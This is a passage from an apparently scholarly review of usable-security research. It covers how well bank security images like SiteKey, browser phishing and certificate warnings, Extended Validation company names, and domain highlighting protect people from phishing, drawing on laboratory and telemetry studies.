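Pressure to finish the tasks is a better objection, but it cannot be the whole explanation. Participants were under the same pressure when the warning appeared, and 14 of the 22 using their own accounts stopped. The pressure may still have led people to continue if the missing picture made them only slightly uneasy. Schechter and colleagues also listed reasons participants might have been more cautious than real customers. Participants knew that researchers were observing them and might have guessed that the study was about security, while a real customer with a bill due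 has more reason to log in than someone doing study tasks for $25.

Patrick suggested a better study design, in which each participant would draw up an investment plan and log in to their bank only once, as a small part of that task. He did not expect this design to show that SiteKey worked well, because he thought any technique that requires people to notice a difference while banking "is bound to have limited success".

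A reader who commented on Patrick's essay argued that the pictures might be a bargain even if they prevented only 8% of losses, because they are cheap. Bank of America responded similarly. Its e-commerce executive Sanjay Gupta told Stone that SiteKey had made the site more secure and was one layer among several: "It's not like we're betting the bank on SiteKey". The value of that 8% depends on whether the picture makes the other 92% less careful. Dhamija thought it might, by giving customers false confidence, and the participant who dismissed the warning is one example.

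### The test repeated outside the laboratory, 2013

Lee and Bauer (2014), in *Studying the Effectiveness of Security Images in Internet Banking*, removed several of the features that Patrick had criticised. They recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, so people took part from wherever they normally used a computer. The participants believed they were testing the deposit feature of a new banking website. Most had to log in five times over at least five days, and they were paid the money "deposited" in their accounts. Each login page told them not to enter a password if they did not recognise their picture and caption, and to email the researchers instead.

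At the last login, an "under maintenance" image replaced the picture for five minutes. Of the 482 people who finished the study, 352 (73%) typed their passwords during that time.

Lee and Bauer also varied the picture and the conditions of the study:

| Version | Typed password | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Picture nine times larger | 33 of 38 | 87% |
| Customer's own uploaded picture | 33 of 40 | 83% |
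| Picture without a caption | 32 of 41 | 78% |
| Double pay | 35 of 45 | 78% |
| Standard picture and caption (control) | 30 of 40 | 75% |
| Must click on the picture | 29 of 39 | 74% |
| Own picture, blinking, must click on it | 29 of 39 | 74% |
| Must copy the caption | 30 of 43 | 70% |
| Two logins instead of five | 26 of 38 | 68% |
| Told that attackers were targeting banks | 30 of 44 | 68% |
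| Must copy a random word from the picture | 21 of 33 | 64% |
| Blinking picture | 24 of 42 | 57% |

Only the blinking picture differed significantly from the control (p = 0.044). Lee and Bauer suggested that banks might try it, but that seems premature because they made eleven comparisons. If none of the changes had any effect, the chance of at least one such result would be roughly 40%. The version that combined blinking with two other features did no better than the ordinary picture.

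The study also gives some evidence on whether people looked at the picture. In the control group, 92.5% did not agree with the statement "I did not look at the security image before I entered my password". Of the 40 people in this group, 30 logged in without their picture, so at least 27 of those 30 did not agree with the statement. This is weak evidence, because Lee and Bauer grouped neutral answers with disagreement and the statement was not specifically about the last login. But many participants also emailed to ask whether they should log in while the picture was under maintenance, so they had plainly seen the change. The researchers told them to wait, which probably lowered the 73% figure.

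The study used real money but a fictitious bank. One participant guessed that it was testing whether people would continue, and wrote that they would never do so with their actual account. Lee and Bauer found only a handful of comments like this. They had also failed to get a certificate for the site, so it lacked HTTPS from the start, and at least one participant asked about that.

### Why the earlier results disagreed

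Before Lee and Bauer, the two main studies of these pictures had reached nearly opposite results. In the Harvard study, 92% of participants logged in even though their picture was missing. In *Forcing Johnny to Login Safely* (2011), Herzberg and Margulies reported that users detected 70% of attacks when they had to click on their picture to log in. Lee and Bauer put the figure for the pictures alone at about 60%. Herzberg and Margulies attributed their 70% detection rate to the clicking, and in *Training Johnny to Authenticate (Safely)* (2012) they compared it with 20% for an ordinary login.

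Clicking is an unlikely explanation, since 74% of Lee and Bauer's participants who had to click still typed their passwords without the picture. Lee and Bauer suggested that people may have clicked on the maintenance image instead. The earlier study's participants were also unusual in that they were taking computer science courses, knew that attacks were coming and could earn up to five bonus points for catching them. The researchers excluded the 26% of participants in the first two semesters who made no effort to detect attacks. So the study mostly measured how well alert, knowledgeable people detect attacks when they can earn a reward for it.

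The smaller gap, between 92% at Harvard and 75% in Lee and Bauer's control group, could well be chance, since one group had only 25 people and the other 40. Lee and Bauer thought the online setting was partly responsible. Both studies also used a maintenance message, so neither measured what people do when the picture disappears without one.

### Fetching the customer's real picture

A phisher does not have to leave the picture out. Jim Youll of Challenge/Response Labs had described a way to obtain it in July 2006, before Schechter and colleagues ran their experiment, and CR-Labs' *Why SiteKey Can't Save You* (2006) explained it for the general public a month later. Soghoian and Jakobsson (2007), in *A Deceit-Augmented Man In The Middle Attack Against Bank of America's SiteKey*, then built a working demonstration from a 130-line script. The phisher's server sits between the customer and the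 bank, talking to both:

1. The customer follows a link to the fake site and types a username and home state.
2. The phisher's server sends these to the real bank. It has no cookie, so the bank treats it as the customer's new computer and asks a personal question.
3. The fake site puts the same question to the customer, and the phisher passes the answer to the bank.
4. The bank accepts the answer and sends back the customer's picture and phrase.
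5. The fake site displays them above a password box. The customer recognises the picture and types the password.
6. The phisher logs in to the account.

PassMark's marketing chief had told a journalist that such an attack was "not possible", because only the bank could read its cookie. The claim about the cookie was true, but a phisher doesn't need the cookie. Customers have to be able to log in from a new computer or an internet café, so the bank must have some way of showing the picture on a computer that doesn't have the cookie.

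The picture is the real one, so looking harder at it does not help. The customer still has two other clues. One is the personal question, which the bank should not need to ask on a familiar computer. But the bank also asks it whenever someone has cleared their cookies, which more than 70% of Lee and Bauer's participants had done at some point. The other clue is the web address, which is not the bank's. Bank of America's website told customers that "when you see your SiteKey, you can be certain" they were at the real site, so a customer who followed this advice had little reason to check the address and would hand over the password.

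Banks could probably detect this attack if one machine requested hundreds of customers' pictures, because RSA Security, which had bought PassMark, also sold software that scored logins for risk. Soghoian and Jakobsson replied that a phisher could spread the requests across thousands of hijacked home computers. Criminals seem to have attacked the system within months of the demonstration, since Gutmann lists an October 2007 report by Youll titled "First live SiteKey exploit seen in operation".

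Other designs tried to fix this weakness. Yahoo attached its picture to the computer instead of the account and showed it before the user typed anything. Users did not have to reveal a secret to see it, even on a new machine, as an article in ACM Queue pointed out. Soghoian and Jakobsson thought Yahoo's version was open to the same attack, but their six steps seem to rely on passing along a personal question, which Yahoo did not ask. A phisher could still leave the picture out. Karlof, Tygar and Wagner (2009) also registered each computer, but replaced the personal questions with an emailed link. In simulated attacks on 200 people outside the laboratory, the link was significantly more secure than the questions.

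### The end of SiteKey

Schechter had told Stone that if a bank asked whether to adopt the pictures, he would advise it to "wait for something better". Bank of America kept SiteKey for another eight years. In June 2015, SecureIDNews' *BofA, Chase adding authentication mechanisms* (2015) reported that the bank would let customers enter their username and password together on its home page, without first seeing a picture. Vanguard, an investment company that had used the same technology, also dropped it that year.

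Bank of America presented the change as a simpler way to sign in, so it is not evidence that the bank had accepted the researchers' findings. The bank offered customers one-time passcodes by phone or email, but a phisher can relay a passcode much as they relayed the SiteKey image. Soghoian and Jakobsson mention that criminals had already done this to Citibank's customers in 2006. Bank of America also offered alerts when an unfamiliar device signed in to a customer's account, and these do not depend on the customer noticing that something is missing.

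## Warnings that interrupt, 2006 to the present

In the 2007 bank study, a full-page warning stopped some of the customers who had already logged in without the padlock or their SiteKey picture, but the signs came in a fixed order, which made their effects harder to compare. Other researchers more directly compared warnings that interrupt users with ones that don't.

### Security toolbars, 2006

Before browsers had phishing warnings, cautious users could install a security toolbar, an add-on that displays information about the current site near the address bar. Wu, Miller and Garfinkel tested such toolbars in *Do Security Toolbars Actually Prevent Phishing Attacks?* (2006) by staging attacks on 30 participants who were playing a role. Dhamija and colleagues reported that participants in this study gave away their information 34% of the time, even with a toolbar. The share of participants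 who did so at least once was higher, because each faced more than one attack. Akhawe and Felt's *Alice in Warningland* (2013)

 puts it at 20 of the 30.

Egelman and colleagues summarised why users did not heed toolbar warnings. Many did not notice them, and others noticed but did not trust them because the site itself looked trustworthy. A brighter toolbar might help users who missed the warning, but it would do little for those who believed the page, which the phisher designs, over the toolbar.

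In a second experiment, with ten participants, the warnings appeared in a box that blocked the page. Nobody typed a password into the fake PayPal site, but four people fell for a fake shopping wish list. People may have taken the warning more seriously when it concerned their money. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison with the toolbars.

### Sixty shoppers and two fake emails, 2008

By 2007, Internet Explorer 7 and Firefox 2 had built-in phishing warnings. The shopping experiment by Egelman and colleagues tested whether these worked any better. Besides the paperclips from Amazon, participants bought a cheap item from a Hong Kong electronics shop on eBay, using their own credit cards and email accounts throughout. After each purchase, the experimenter sent a phishing email made to look as if it came from the shop. The fake Amazon message said the order was delayed and Amazon would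 cancel it unless the customer followed a link.

The links led to fake login pages at amazonaccounts.net and ebay-login.net. Microsoft had agreed to add these addresses to its list of phishing sites so that Internet Explorer would react to them, and the researchers edited Firefox's list themselves.

Of the 60 participants, 58 followed at least one of the links, partly because the emails arrived just as they were expecting news of an order. The paper describes these 58 as having fallen for the phishing messages, but most of them had not yet seen a warning or typed anything.

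The researchers grouped people by the browser they already used. Twenty had Firefox, which dimmed the page and put a dialog box over it. Another 20 had Internet Explorer with its active warning, a full page with a recommendation to close the site and a link to continue. Ten had Internet Explorer with its passive warning, a small box whose only option was to dismiss it. The last ten used older browsers and saw no warning.

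| | Firefox, active | Internet Explorer, active | Internet Explorer, passive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Saw a warning | 20 | 19 | 8 |
| Read one completely | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Understood its meaning | 17 | 10 | 3 |
| Understood the choices | 19 | 12 | 5 |
| Typed information into a fake site | 0 | 9 | 9 |

In the control group, which saw no warning, nine of the ten people followed a link and typed in their information. Nine of the ten people who saw the passive warning also fell victim, and only one person heeded it.

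Egelman and colleagues say that 79% of participants heeded the active warnings, but their table shows 30 of 39, or 77%. They probably got 79% by dividing the 31 people who heeded any warning, including one who heeded the passive warning, by the 39 who saw an active one.

The comparison does not isolate the effect of interruption. The passive box was easier to miss, but it also gave no advice and left the fake site in full view. People had also chosen their own browsers, so Firefox's perfect score might partly reflect who used Firefox. The groups did not differ significantly in time spent online, and each active group contained seven people with none of the technical experience the researchers asked about. These similarities make a large difference between the groups less likely but do not rule it out.

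### Where the warnings lost people

Egelman and colleagues analysed the results with Wogalter's Communication-Human Information Processing model, which comes from general research on warnings. Its stages resemble those in Cranor's framework. People have to notice the warning, keep their attention on it, understand it, believe it and care enough to act.

The passive box took up to five seconds to appear, and anyone who was already typing dismissed it with their next keystroke. Six of the ten participants missed the warning at least once because they were looking at the keyboard or the password field, and two missed it on both fake sites.

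The other seven victims in that group had seen the box at least once, although some may have typed their information only on the site where they missed it. Those who read the box understood that it concerned security but did not know what to do next, so showing it on time might not have protected many of them.

Everyone in the active Internet Explorer group who reached a fake site saw the warning, but nearly half went past it. Many said they had seen the same warning before on sites they trusted, with comments such as "Oh, I always ignore those" and "I see them daily". They were probably thinking of Internet Explorer's certificate warning, which looked similar and often appeared on harmless sites. Half of the group recognised the phishing warning, compared with a fifth of the Firefox group, whose warning looked unlike any other.

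Across all the groups, people who trusted a warning tended to obey it, with a correlation of 0.76. All but three of the people who ignored a warning said they had not trusted it. Two of those three trusted the Internet Explorer warning but thought the danger was minor. One reasoned that the browser would not have offered a way to continue if the site were dangerous.

Warnings could work even when users did not read them in full. More Firefox users understood the warning than read all of it, presumably because the main message was clear at a glance. Two Internet Explorer users never read theirs. They closed the window and clicked the link in the email again, four or five times, before deciding that the site was broken. The warning still protected them, because the easiest way to dismiss it was to leave the site.

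Many people protected by the warnings did not understand the attack. About a third of those who left the fake sites thought that leaving had cancelled their orders. When the researchers asked 25 participants where the fraudulent links had come from, only three realised that an outsider had sent the emails.

An interruption can also make people check evidence they had overlooked, though they may still misunderstand it. Eleven of the 20 Firefox users re-examined the email or the web address after the warning appeared, and several noticed that the address was wrong. Four Internet Explorer users also looked for further evidence, but misread it and gave away their information. One explained that the page was at amazonaccounts.com, "which is a genuine address".

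### Certificate warnings in the laboratory, 2009

Browsers show a phishing warning when a site is on a list of known frauds, and a certificate warning when they cannot confirm that they have reached the right server. In the second case, the browser usually cannot tell whether the cause is an attacker on the network impersonating the site or an honest site whose owner let the certificate expire, installed one for a different name, or issued it without a certificate authority.

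Sunshine and colleagues studied these warnings in *Crying Wolf* (2009). They first surveyed 409 people online, and fewer than half said they would continue after seeing such a warning. They then brought 100 people into a laboratory to look up information on their bank's website and on a university library's website, and triggered certificate warnings on both. The click-through rates, as Akhawe and Felt report them, were much higher than the survey answers implied:

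| Warning | Bank | Library |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox 2 | 90% | 95% |
| Internet Explorer 7 | 90% | 100% |
| Firefox 3 | 55% | 60% |

Firefox 2 showed a dialog box like the one that most participants in Dhamija and colleagues' study had dismissed without reading. Firefox 3 instead showed a full-page warning that took several clicks to get past. Fewer people clicked through the Firefox 3 warning, but some of that drop reflects confusion more than caution, since some participants found the process too complicated and asked to switch browsers. People clicked through only slightly less often on their bank's website than on the library's, although they had far more to lose at the bank.

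Fewer than half of the people surveyed could accurately explain the warning in their own words, and some thought it concerned viruses. One wrote, "I use a Mac so nothing bad would happen". Having a Mac might help against some viruses, but it does not stop an impostor on the network from reading what a person sends.

The laboratory figures varied between studies. When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues repeated the experiment with a more representative group, Firefox's large advantage disappeared. At their bank's site, 80% of people using Firefox 3.5 clicked through the warning, compared with 72% of those using Internet Explorer 7. In the 2007 bank study, only 36% of customers using their own accounts had gone past a version of the same Internet Explorer warning.

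When Sotirakopoulos and colleagues asked people about their choices afterwards, 46% said they had clicked through because they felt safe in the laboratory or wanted to finish the task. The researchers concluded that the setting had inflated their own results and those of the original study.

### Twenty-five million real warnings, 2013

By then, many security experts regarded warnings as hopeless. They often quoted Felten and McGraw's line that, offered a choice between security and dancing pigs, "the user will pick dancing pigs every time". Akhawe and Felt checked this against what people did at home and at work. Firefox and Chrome collect usage statistics from people who agree to share them, and the researchers added code to count how often these people saw a warning and clicked through it. They recorded 25.4 million warnings in about two months, mostly in May and June 2013.

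| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate | 33.0% | 70.2% |

People turned back most of the time for five of the six kinds of warning. The phishing and malware results are the most encouraging because nearly all of those warnings are correct, so anyone who turned back almost certainly avoided a dangerous page. Clicking through a phishing warning is also less serious than typing a password into the page behind it, so the share of people who came to harm was probably smaller than the share who clicked through.

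Akhawe and Felt gave two main reasons why their results differed from earlier ones. Browser makers had replaced many of the old designs, in some cases because experiments had shown that they failed, and laboratory participants had felt unusually safe. Both explanations are plausible, and the telemetry cannot distinguish between them.

The Firefox figure for certificates is based on only 10,976 warnings, all shown to people testing pre-release versions, because the original count had mixed full-page warnings with ones inside small embedded frames that people might not see. Only about 1% of Firefox users shared their data. Akhawe and Felt thought these users might be more willing than others to click through dialogs, in which case the true click-through rates would be lower.

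Technical skill did not seem to make people more likely to heed warnings. Linux users, who tend to be technically experienced, clicked through 34.8% of Firefox's phishing warnings, compared with 8.9% for Windows users, though Linux offers no special protection against phishing. In the earlier study by Egelman and colleagues, Internet Explorer users with more technical experience were also more likely to ignore the warnings. Experts may be more confident that they can handle a dangerous page, or more curious to see it.

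The results also cast doubt on the idea that extra clicks deter people. Chrome's phishing warning took two clicks to bypass and Firefox's took one, yet Chrome's had the higher click-through rate. Among people who made the first two of the three clicks needed to bypass Firefox's certificate warning, 84% made the third. Akhawe and Felt suggested that people decide once, when the warning appears, and then take whatever steps are needed to carry out the decision.

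### Why Chrome users dismissed so many certificate warnings

Chrome's 70.2% click-through rate for certificate warnings partly reflects how often the browser repeated them, so it is not simply a measure of user carelessness. Firefox by default remembered a person's decision to accept a site's certificate and did not warn them again, while Chrome warned them on every visit. In Akhawe and Felt's example, a person turns back from one site and visits another nine times despite the warning. The same behaviour produces a click-through rate of 50% in Firefox and 90% in Chrome.

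Chrome also did not let people bypass certificate errors on some important sites, including Google, PayPal and Twitter. Those warnings had no link to click, so the researchers left them out of the clickthrough rate. If Chrome users would never have clicked through them, this could account for up to 15 of the 37 points between the browsers.

The design of the warning mattered too. In a later experiment, Google briefly put a version of Firefox's warning into Chrome. *Improving SSL Warnings* (Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, 2015) reports that design accounted for between a third and a half of the difference in behaviour between the two browsers' users.

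### A new design for Chrome, 2014

Felt and colleagues then tried to write a better certificate warning, one that people would understand or, failing that, would at least heed by not continuing to the site. The old Chrome warning said that the server's certificate came from an issuer the computer's operating system did not trust. The new one had the title "Your connection is not private" and a single sentence saying that attackers might be trying to steal information such as passwords, messages or credit cards. The old text scored at an eleventh-grade level on a readability formula, and the new text scored between sixth and seventh grade.

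To test whether people understood the new design, the researchers collected 7,537 answers to one-question surveys on news sites and similar pages. Each question included a picture of a warning with text from the new design or from one of four existing browsers. One question asked what might happen to someone who ignored the error while checking email. The two choices were that a hacker might read the email, which is correct, or that the computer might get malware.

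With the new text, 49.2% of people chose correctly, up from 37.7% with the old Chrome text. This was the best result of the five texts, and about the 50% expected from guessing. The other four scored below 50%, so they may have misled people into thinking about malware.

The new text did not improve people's understanding of what data was at risk. When the warning concerned Bank of America's website, 18% realised that an attacker might see only their bank statements, the same share as with the old text. Most people thought that everything on the list was at risk, including the documents on their own computer. They were better at judging when a warning was likely to matter. With every version, people rated an attack as more likely while paying bills than while watching films.

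Felt and colleagues also made the warning's button for returning to safety bright blue and changed the link for continuing to plain text that people could see only after clicking "Advanced". They call this *opinionated design* because the layout favours one choice.

In the summer of 2014, researchers randomly assigned users of pre-release versions of Chrome to see different warnings. They measured adherence, the share of warnings after which people turned back, which equals 100% minus the click-through rate.

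| Text | Appearance | Adherence |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 30.9% |
| New | Old | 32.1% |
| New | New, grey background | 58.3% |
| New | New, yellow background | 53.3% |

Rewriting the text made almost no difference, but changing the appearance raised adherence by 26 percentage points. The results for each version came from more than 4,000 warnings, and because the assignment was random, differences between users cannot explain a gap this large. When Google released the grey version to everyone in Chrome 37, adherence rose from 37% to 62%.

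This is good evidence that a browser can change what people do without changing what they understand. Whether that is an improvement depends on how many of the warnings are about real threats. Some people may have turned back because they did not realise they could continue. Felt and colleagues worried about this, but had no direct way to count people who gave up in frustration or switched browsers. They watched Chrome's help pages for complaints about a missing link and found none. A browser could get 100% adherence by removing the link, so the adherence rate alone is a poor measure of how well a warning works.

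### Habituation

People who repeatedly see the same warning without anything bad happening tend to stop paying attention to it, which psychologists call *habituation*. Egelman and colleagues note that habituation can spread from one warning to another, citing an earlier experiment by Amer and Maris (2006) on Windows dialog boxes. After several repetitions, participants dismissed the boxes without reading them, and they continued to do so when a similar but different warning appeared in another situation.

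Egelman and colleagues found signs of the same thing in their shoppers. People who recognised a warning were less likely to read all of it (a correlation of -0.31) and more likely to ignore it (0.51). These figures partly reflect the difference between the browsers, though. Internet Explorer users both recognised and ignored their warning more often, and the warning's design alone could have led them to ignore it.

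The telemetry from 2013 gives a larger but less direct picture. Chrome users who clicked through a certificate warning usually did so fast, with 47% deciding within 1.5 seconds. It took 3.5 seconds for the same share of those who turned back to decide. The type of error also made a difference:

| Error | Share of warnings | Click-through rate | Time in which about half clicked through |
|---|---|---|---|
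| Unknown issuer | 56.0% | 81.8% | 1.7 seconds |
| Wrong name | 25.0% | 62.8% | 2.2 seconds |
| Expired certificate | 17.6% | 57.4% | 2.7 seconds |

People dismissed the most common error fastest and most often, as habituation would predict. Akhawe and Felt also raise the possibility that people may have been responding to what they knew about the site. A site whose certificate has an unknown issuer produces the warning from the first visit, so regular visitors expect it. An expired certificate usually appears on a site that worked the day before, so the warning surprises them. Under either explanation, the differences show that at least some people took in the warning's content before clicking.

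Adherence to Chrome's new warning barely changed in the months after its release. Felt and colleagues measured 62% adherence over 20.2 million warnings in about four weeks from late August 2014, and 61% over 26.5 million from early December to early January. Strong habituation should have lowered the second figure, so the improvement was not just a reaction to something new.

That is reassuring about rare warnings but is weak evidence about frequent ones. Most Chrome users saw a certificate warning once a month or less, so they had little chance to get used to it. The shopper in 2008, by contrast, complained that "my own PC constantly bombards me with similar messages."

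### When dismissing a warning is reasonable

People who ignore warnings out of habit may still be making the right choice most of the time. Akhawe and Felt cite Sunshine and colleagues' finding that 20% of the thousand most popular encrypted sites triggered a false certificate warning because they were set up incorrectly. How seriously people should take a warning depends on the ratio of real attacks to false alarms.

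Suppose, to use invented numbers, that attackers impersonate a site in one visit out of every million, and that the browser always detects this. Suppose also that faulty certificates cause a false alarm in one visit out of every thousand. Ten million visits then produce 10 real warnings and about 10,000 false ones. The chance that any given warning is real is

10 / (10 + 10,000) ≈ 0.1%.

If an attack would cost the visitor $500 and 0.1% of warnings are real, clicking through costs 50 cents on average. If turning back takes a dollar's worth of time and trouble, clicking through is the better choice, even though the browser has caught every attack. With these costs, turning back is better only when more than one warning in 500 is real.

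Now suppose that the visitor is going to a bank, which looks after its certificates carefully and causes a false alarm in only one visit out of 100,000. With the same rate of attack, ten million visits produce 10 real warnings and 100 false ones:

10 / (10 + 100) ≈ 9%.

Clicking through now costs about $45 on average, so the visitor is better off turning back. The warning may look the same on both sites. Some people reason the opposite way, including a few in Sunshine and colleagues' study who thought a warning at a bank was less likely to be real because banks have good security.

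The calculation also depends on what people have to lose. Felt and colleagues mention certificate warnings that Syrian internet users saw when their government allegedly attacked connections to Facebook. A one-in-a-thousand risk is far too high for a dissident who might go to prison.

Because of this, a click-through rate of 70% does not show that 70% of decisions were mistakes. The telemetry did not record which certificate warnings were false alarms. Akhawe and Felt still wanted the rate to be close to zero, but they expected much of the reduction to come from browsers showing fewer false warnings. In the first example above, a tenfold cut in false alarms would raise the chance that a warning is real to about 1% and the average cost of clicking through to about $5, so by the same reasoning the same visitor should turn back.

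Phishing and malware warnings are very rarely false alarms, so people don't have the same excuse for clicking through them. But when they look like certificate warnings, as they did in Internet Explorer 7, people who have sensibly learned to ignore certificate warnings can end up ignoring them too. Felt and colleagues reserved Chrome's red background for phishing and malware warnings partly to prevent this.

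### Asking people on the spot, 2018

Telemetry records what people do but not why. In *An experience sampling study of user reactions to browser warnings*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users who had just seen a real warning, and asked why they had heeded or ignored it. Experience sampling means asking people about an event as it happens in their ordinary lives, so that they do not have to remember it later or imagine it in a laboratory.

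The many reasons depended on the situation. Unlike the older studies, this one found no single main failure, such as habituation, that stopped people from making good decisions. Reeder and colleagues concluded that further progress would require clearing up a range of smaller misunderstandings, each tied to particular circumstances.

People who dismiss a warning automatically may, when asked why, give a more thoughtful reason than the real one. The warnings had also changed a great deal since 2008, so these answers do not contradict the shoppers who ignored Internet Explorer's warning because they saw similar ones every day. The answers fit the view that habituation is mostly a problem with frequent, poorly designed warnings, and that browser makers had dealt with the worst of that problem.

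Chrome's 2026 permission prompt for unencrypted connections will test that view. An attacker can exploit an unencrypted connection, but in most cases no attacker is present. People who continue will therefore usually come to no harm, as with most certificate warnings, and those who see the prompt often may learn to click through it without reading.

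## Address-bar cues tested on Chrome users, 2019 to 2023

In 2019 Google's Chrome team tested the Extended Validation (EV) display, which showed a company's name beside the address, by hiding it from some users and measuring their behavior. If people relied on the name, they should have become more cautious when it disappeared.

### Two weeks without company names

Thompson and colleagues compared two random groups, each with 1% of the people using Chrome's main release, or millions of users. One group still saw the company name, while the other saw only an ordinary padlock. The main data cover 15 to 28 January 2019. People would also see a padlock without a name on a perfect copy of the site at a look-alike domain, since a fraudster is not supposed to be able to get an EV certificate for the real company.

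Usage statistics cannot record whether someone feels uneasy, so the researchers picked actions that unease might affect:

| Behaviour on sites with EV certificates | With the name | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Visits to these sites, as a share of all page visits | 6.18% | 6.18% |
| Time on page | 2,610 seconds | 2,622 seconds |
| Closed the tab | 31.64% | 31.58% |
| Left with the back or forward button | 3.61% | 3.61% |
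| Reloaded the page | 0.96% | 0.96% |
| Started a download | 3.77% | 3.44% |
| Submitted a form | 43.45% | 43.49% |
| Accepted Chrome's offer to fill in card details | 55.52% | 55.91% |
| Opened the site-information panel | 0.25% | 0.02% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The panel opens when someone clicks on the padlock or the company name, and it leads to the site's certificate, cookies and permissions. People who could see the name opened the panel more than ten times as often, but they rarely did anything there. The two groups examined certificates about equally often per page visit. Thompson and colleagues suggest that people may have clicked the name by accident because it was a large target, or that they were curious about it but didn't use it to make decisions.

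The researchers also compared three measures on each of the 20 most visited EV sites. Six of the 60 comparisons had a p-value below 0.05, where chance alone would produce about three. Five of the six were drops in page visits. Only one difference remained significant after a correction for the number of tests. Users of that site, which the researchers did not identify, averaged 18.6 visits with the name shown and 14.3 without it. The researchers class this effect as small because individual users vary widely, but a fall of 23% would matter to most businesses. They could not adjust these counts for how much each person browsed overall, so the drop may have nothing to do with the name.

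### What the experiment could detect

In a study of millions of users, a null result can rule out even small effects. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the form submission rate runs from a fall of 0.30 percentage points to a rise of 0.37. If hiding the name had prevented 1% of form submissions, the rate would have fallen by 0.43 points, which is outside that range. The evidence on downloads is much weaker. The interval for downloads includes a fall of 1.05 points from a base of 3.77%, so hiding the name could have prevented more than a quarter of them.

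The sites were all genuine, though, which limits what the results can show about phishing. Someone who noticed that the name was missing, checked the address, found it correct and logged in would have acted correctly, but would be indistinguishable in Chrome's statistics from someone who never looked. The counts also cover two weeks, so a customer who hesitated on the first visit and then got used to the change would barely affect them. Subtler caution, such as using a throwaway password, would not appear in them at all.

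A missing name on a familiar page is also different from a missing name next to a plainly wrong address. A visitor to a fake PayPal page might notice that the name was gone, check the address and catch the fraud. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this, but argue that the name was supposed to help people when the address was not enough.

The experiment is strong evidence that people do not stop when the name is removed from a page that otherwise looks right, but weaker evidence that the name never helped anyone detect an attack.

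### The case for company names, and the reply

Company names in the address bar were meant to show who runs a site, which an address cannot do reliably. A verified name might have helped the participants in a 2006 study who rejected E*Trade's genuine page at everypath.com.

Company names are not unique. One researcher registered a company called "Stripe, Inc." in a different US state from the payments firm and obtained an EV certificate for it. Another obtained one for a company named "Identity Verified", which could make a fraudulent site look as if someone had vouched for it.

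Browsers showed a country code beside the company's name, which might expose an impostor registered abroad. Thompson and colleagues tested this by showing 592 Americans a PayPal login page and 650 Britons an HSBC one. The code was correct, missing, or wrong (Mexico, Russia or Brazil). Most people felt comfortable logging in whichever version they saw, and the differences between versions were not significant. At most 8% of any American group and 5% of any British group mentioned an odd code, including one person who noticed "the MX on a PayPal page" but thought it "seems legit."

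Every version showed the correct company name, so this survey did not test whether people would notice a wrong or missing one. When asked to explain their answers, no more than 2% of people in any group mentioned the EV certificate. People more often cited the padlock, "https", or their familiarity with the page.

In a second survey, 595 people saw either Safari's older display, with the company name in place of the address, or its newer one, with the domain in green. The two groups' comfort levels did not differ significantly. But 13% of the Americans who saw the company name complained that they could not see the address, compared with 4% of those who saw the domain.

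An EV display may help an attacker. In *Real-World Decision Making*, Kelley and Bertenthal paid people to judge quickly and accurately whether simulated websites were safe, and tracked their mouse movements. Some fake sites had EV certificates naming a plausible but wrong company, such as "ebuy" for a fake eBay. People searched fake sites less when the browser displayed such a certificate. When the researchers altered the addresses, participants relied mainly on the padlock.

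The way browsers displayed company names may partly explain why people overlooked them. Sobey and colleagues found that none of their 28 participants noticed Firefox's EV display, while half noticed a more prominent one that the researchers had designed. But only a few of those who noticed it seemed to use it in their decisions. Jackson and colleagues' 2007 laboratory test also found that an EV display did not help people detect attacks.

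Hunt objects more generally, in *The decreasing usefulness of positive visual security indicators*, that fraudsters can obtain or fake signs of safety. Thompson and colleagues recommend that browsers show warnings instead, for example when a domain is suspiciously similar to a popular one. Software would then do the comparison that nearly everyone got wrong with bankofthevvest.com. This is a better use of people's attention, but a warning protects people only after the browser has recognised the site as suspicious. A company name in the address bar would work without that recognition, if people used it.

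### Making the domain stand out

Thompson and colleagues also tested different ways of displaying the address. They showed 1,180 Americans a Google login page at accounts.google.com.amp.tinyurl.com. Each person saw either Chrome's normal address bar or one of six alternatives that used colour or layout to emphasise tinyurl.com.

When participants were asked to identify the website, 85% answered Google and 13% correctly identified it from the address. The 85% may slightly overstate how many were fooled, because some people could have taken the question to mean "what does this page look like?" But most people in every group also said they would be comfortable logging in, and the format made no significant difference. One person felt very comfortable "because the URL looks like a Google page should".

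The reasons people gave are consistent with a small benefit from the new formats. With the normal address bar, 23% of people who gave a reason said the address looked odd. With the six new formats, the figure was 27% to 33% depending on the format, and about 30% overall. The seven-point gap could be due to chance in samples of this size. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that a larger survey might find a real difference, but doubt it would be large.

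Browsers had already highlighted the domain more mildly for years, in black against grey. Lin, Greenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Does Domain Highlighting Help People Identify Phishing Sites?*, showed 22 people eight real and eight fake pages in Internet Explorer 8. They first judged the pages however they liked, and rated 57% of the fakes safe. The researchers then told them to look at the address bar and judge the pages again, and they rated 44% of the fakes safe.

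Nine of the 22 people had relied only on the page's content, and the instruction helped them little because they could not interpret the address. One noticed that the highlighted part of a fake bank page's address was strange but still rated the page as trustworthy because "banks are secure". Three of the six people who used a mixture of evidence spotted the number 1 in "paypa1" but trusted the page anyway. Four of the seven who consistently checked the address bar still missed at least half of the fake pages.

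Every page in that experiment had highlighting, so nobody could tell whether it helped. Xiong, Proctor and colleagues (2017), in *Is Domain Highlighting Actually Helpful in Identifying Phishing Web Pages?*, added pages without it. They tested 320 people online and 32 students in a laboratory with an eye tracker. The table gives the share of participants whose average rating for the fakes was "safe":

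| Test | Highlighted | Not highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Online, free to use any evidence | 48% | 50% |
| Online, with the instruction to check the address bar | 30% | 33% |
| Laboratory, free to use any evidence | 44% | 69% |
| Laboratory, with the instruction to check the address bar | 12% | 19% |

Highlighting had no significant effect in either experiment. Online, the share of people fooled fell by only two or three percentage points with highlighting and by about 18 with the instruction. Practice could explain some of the latter improvement, since the instruction always came second. The 25-point gap in the laboratory could easily be chance, because it was between 7 of 16 people and 11 of 16.

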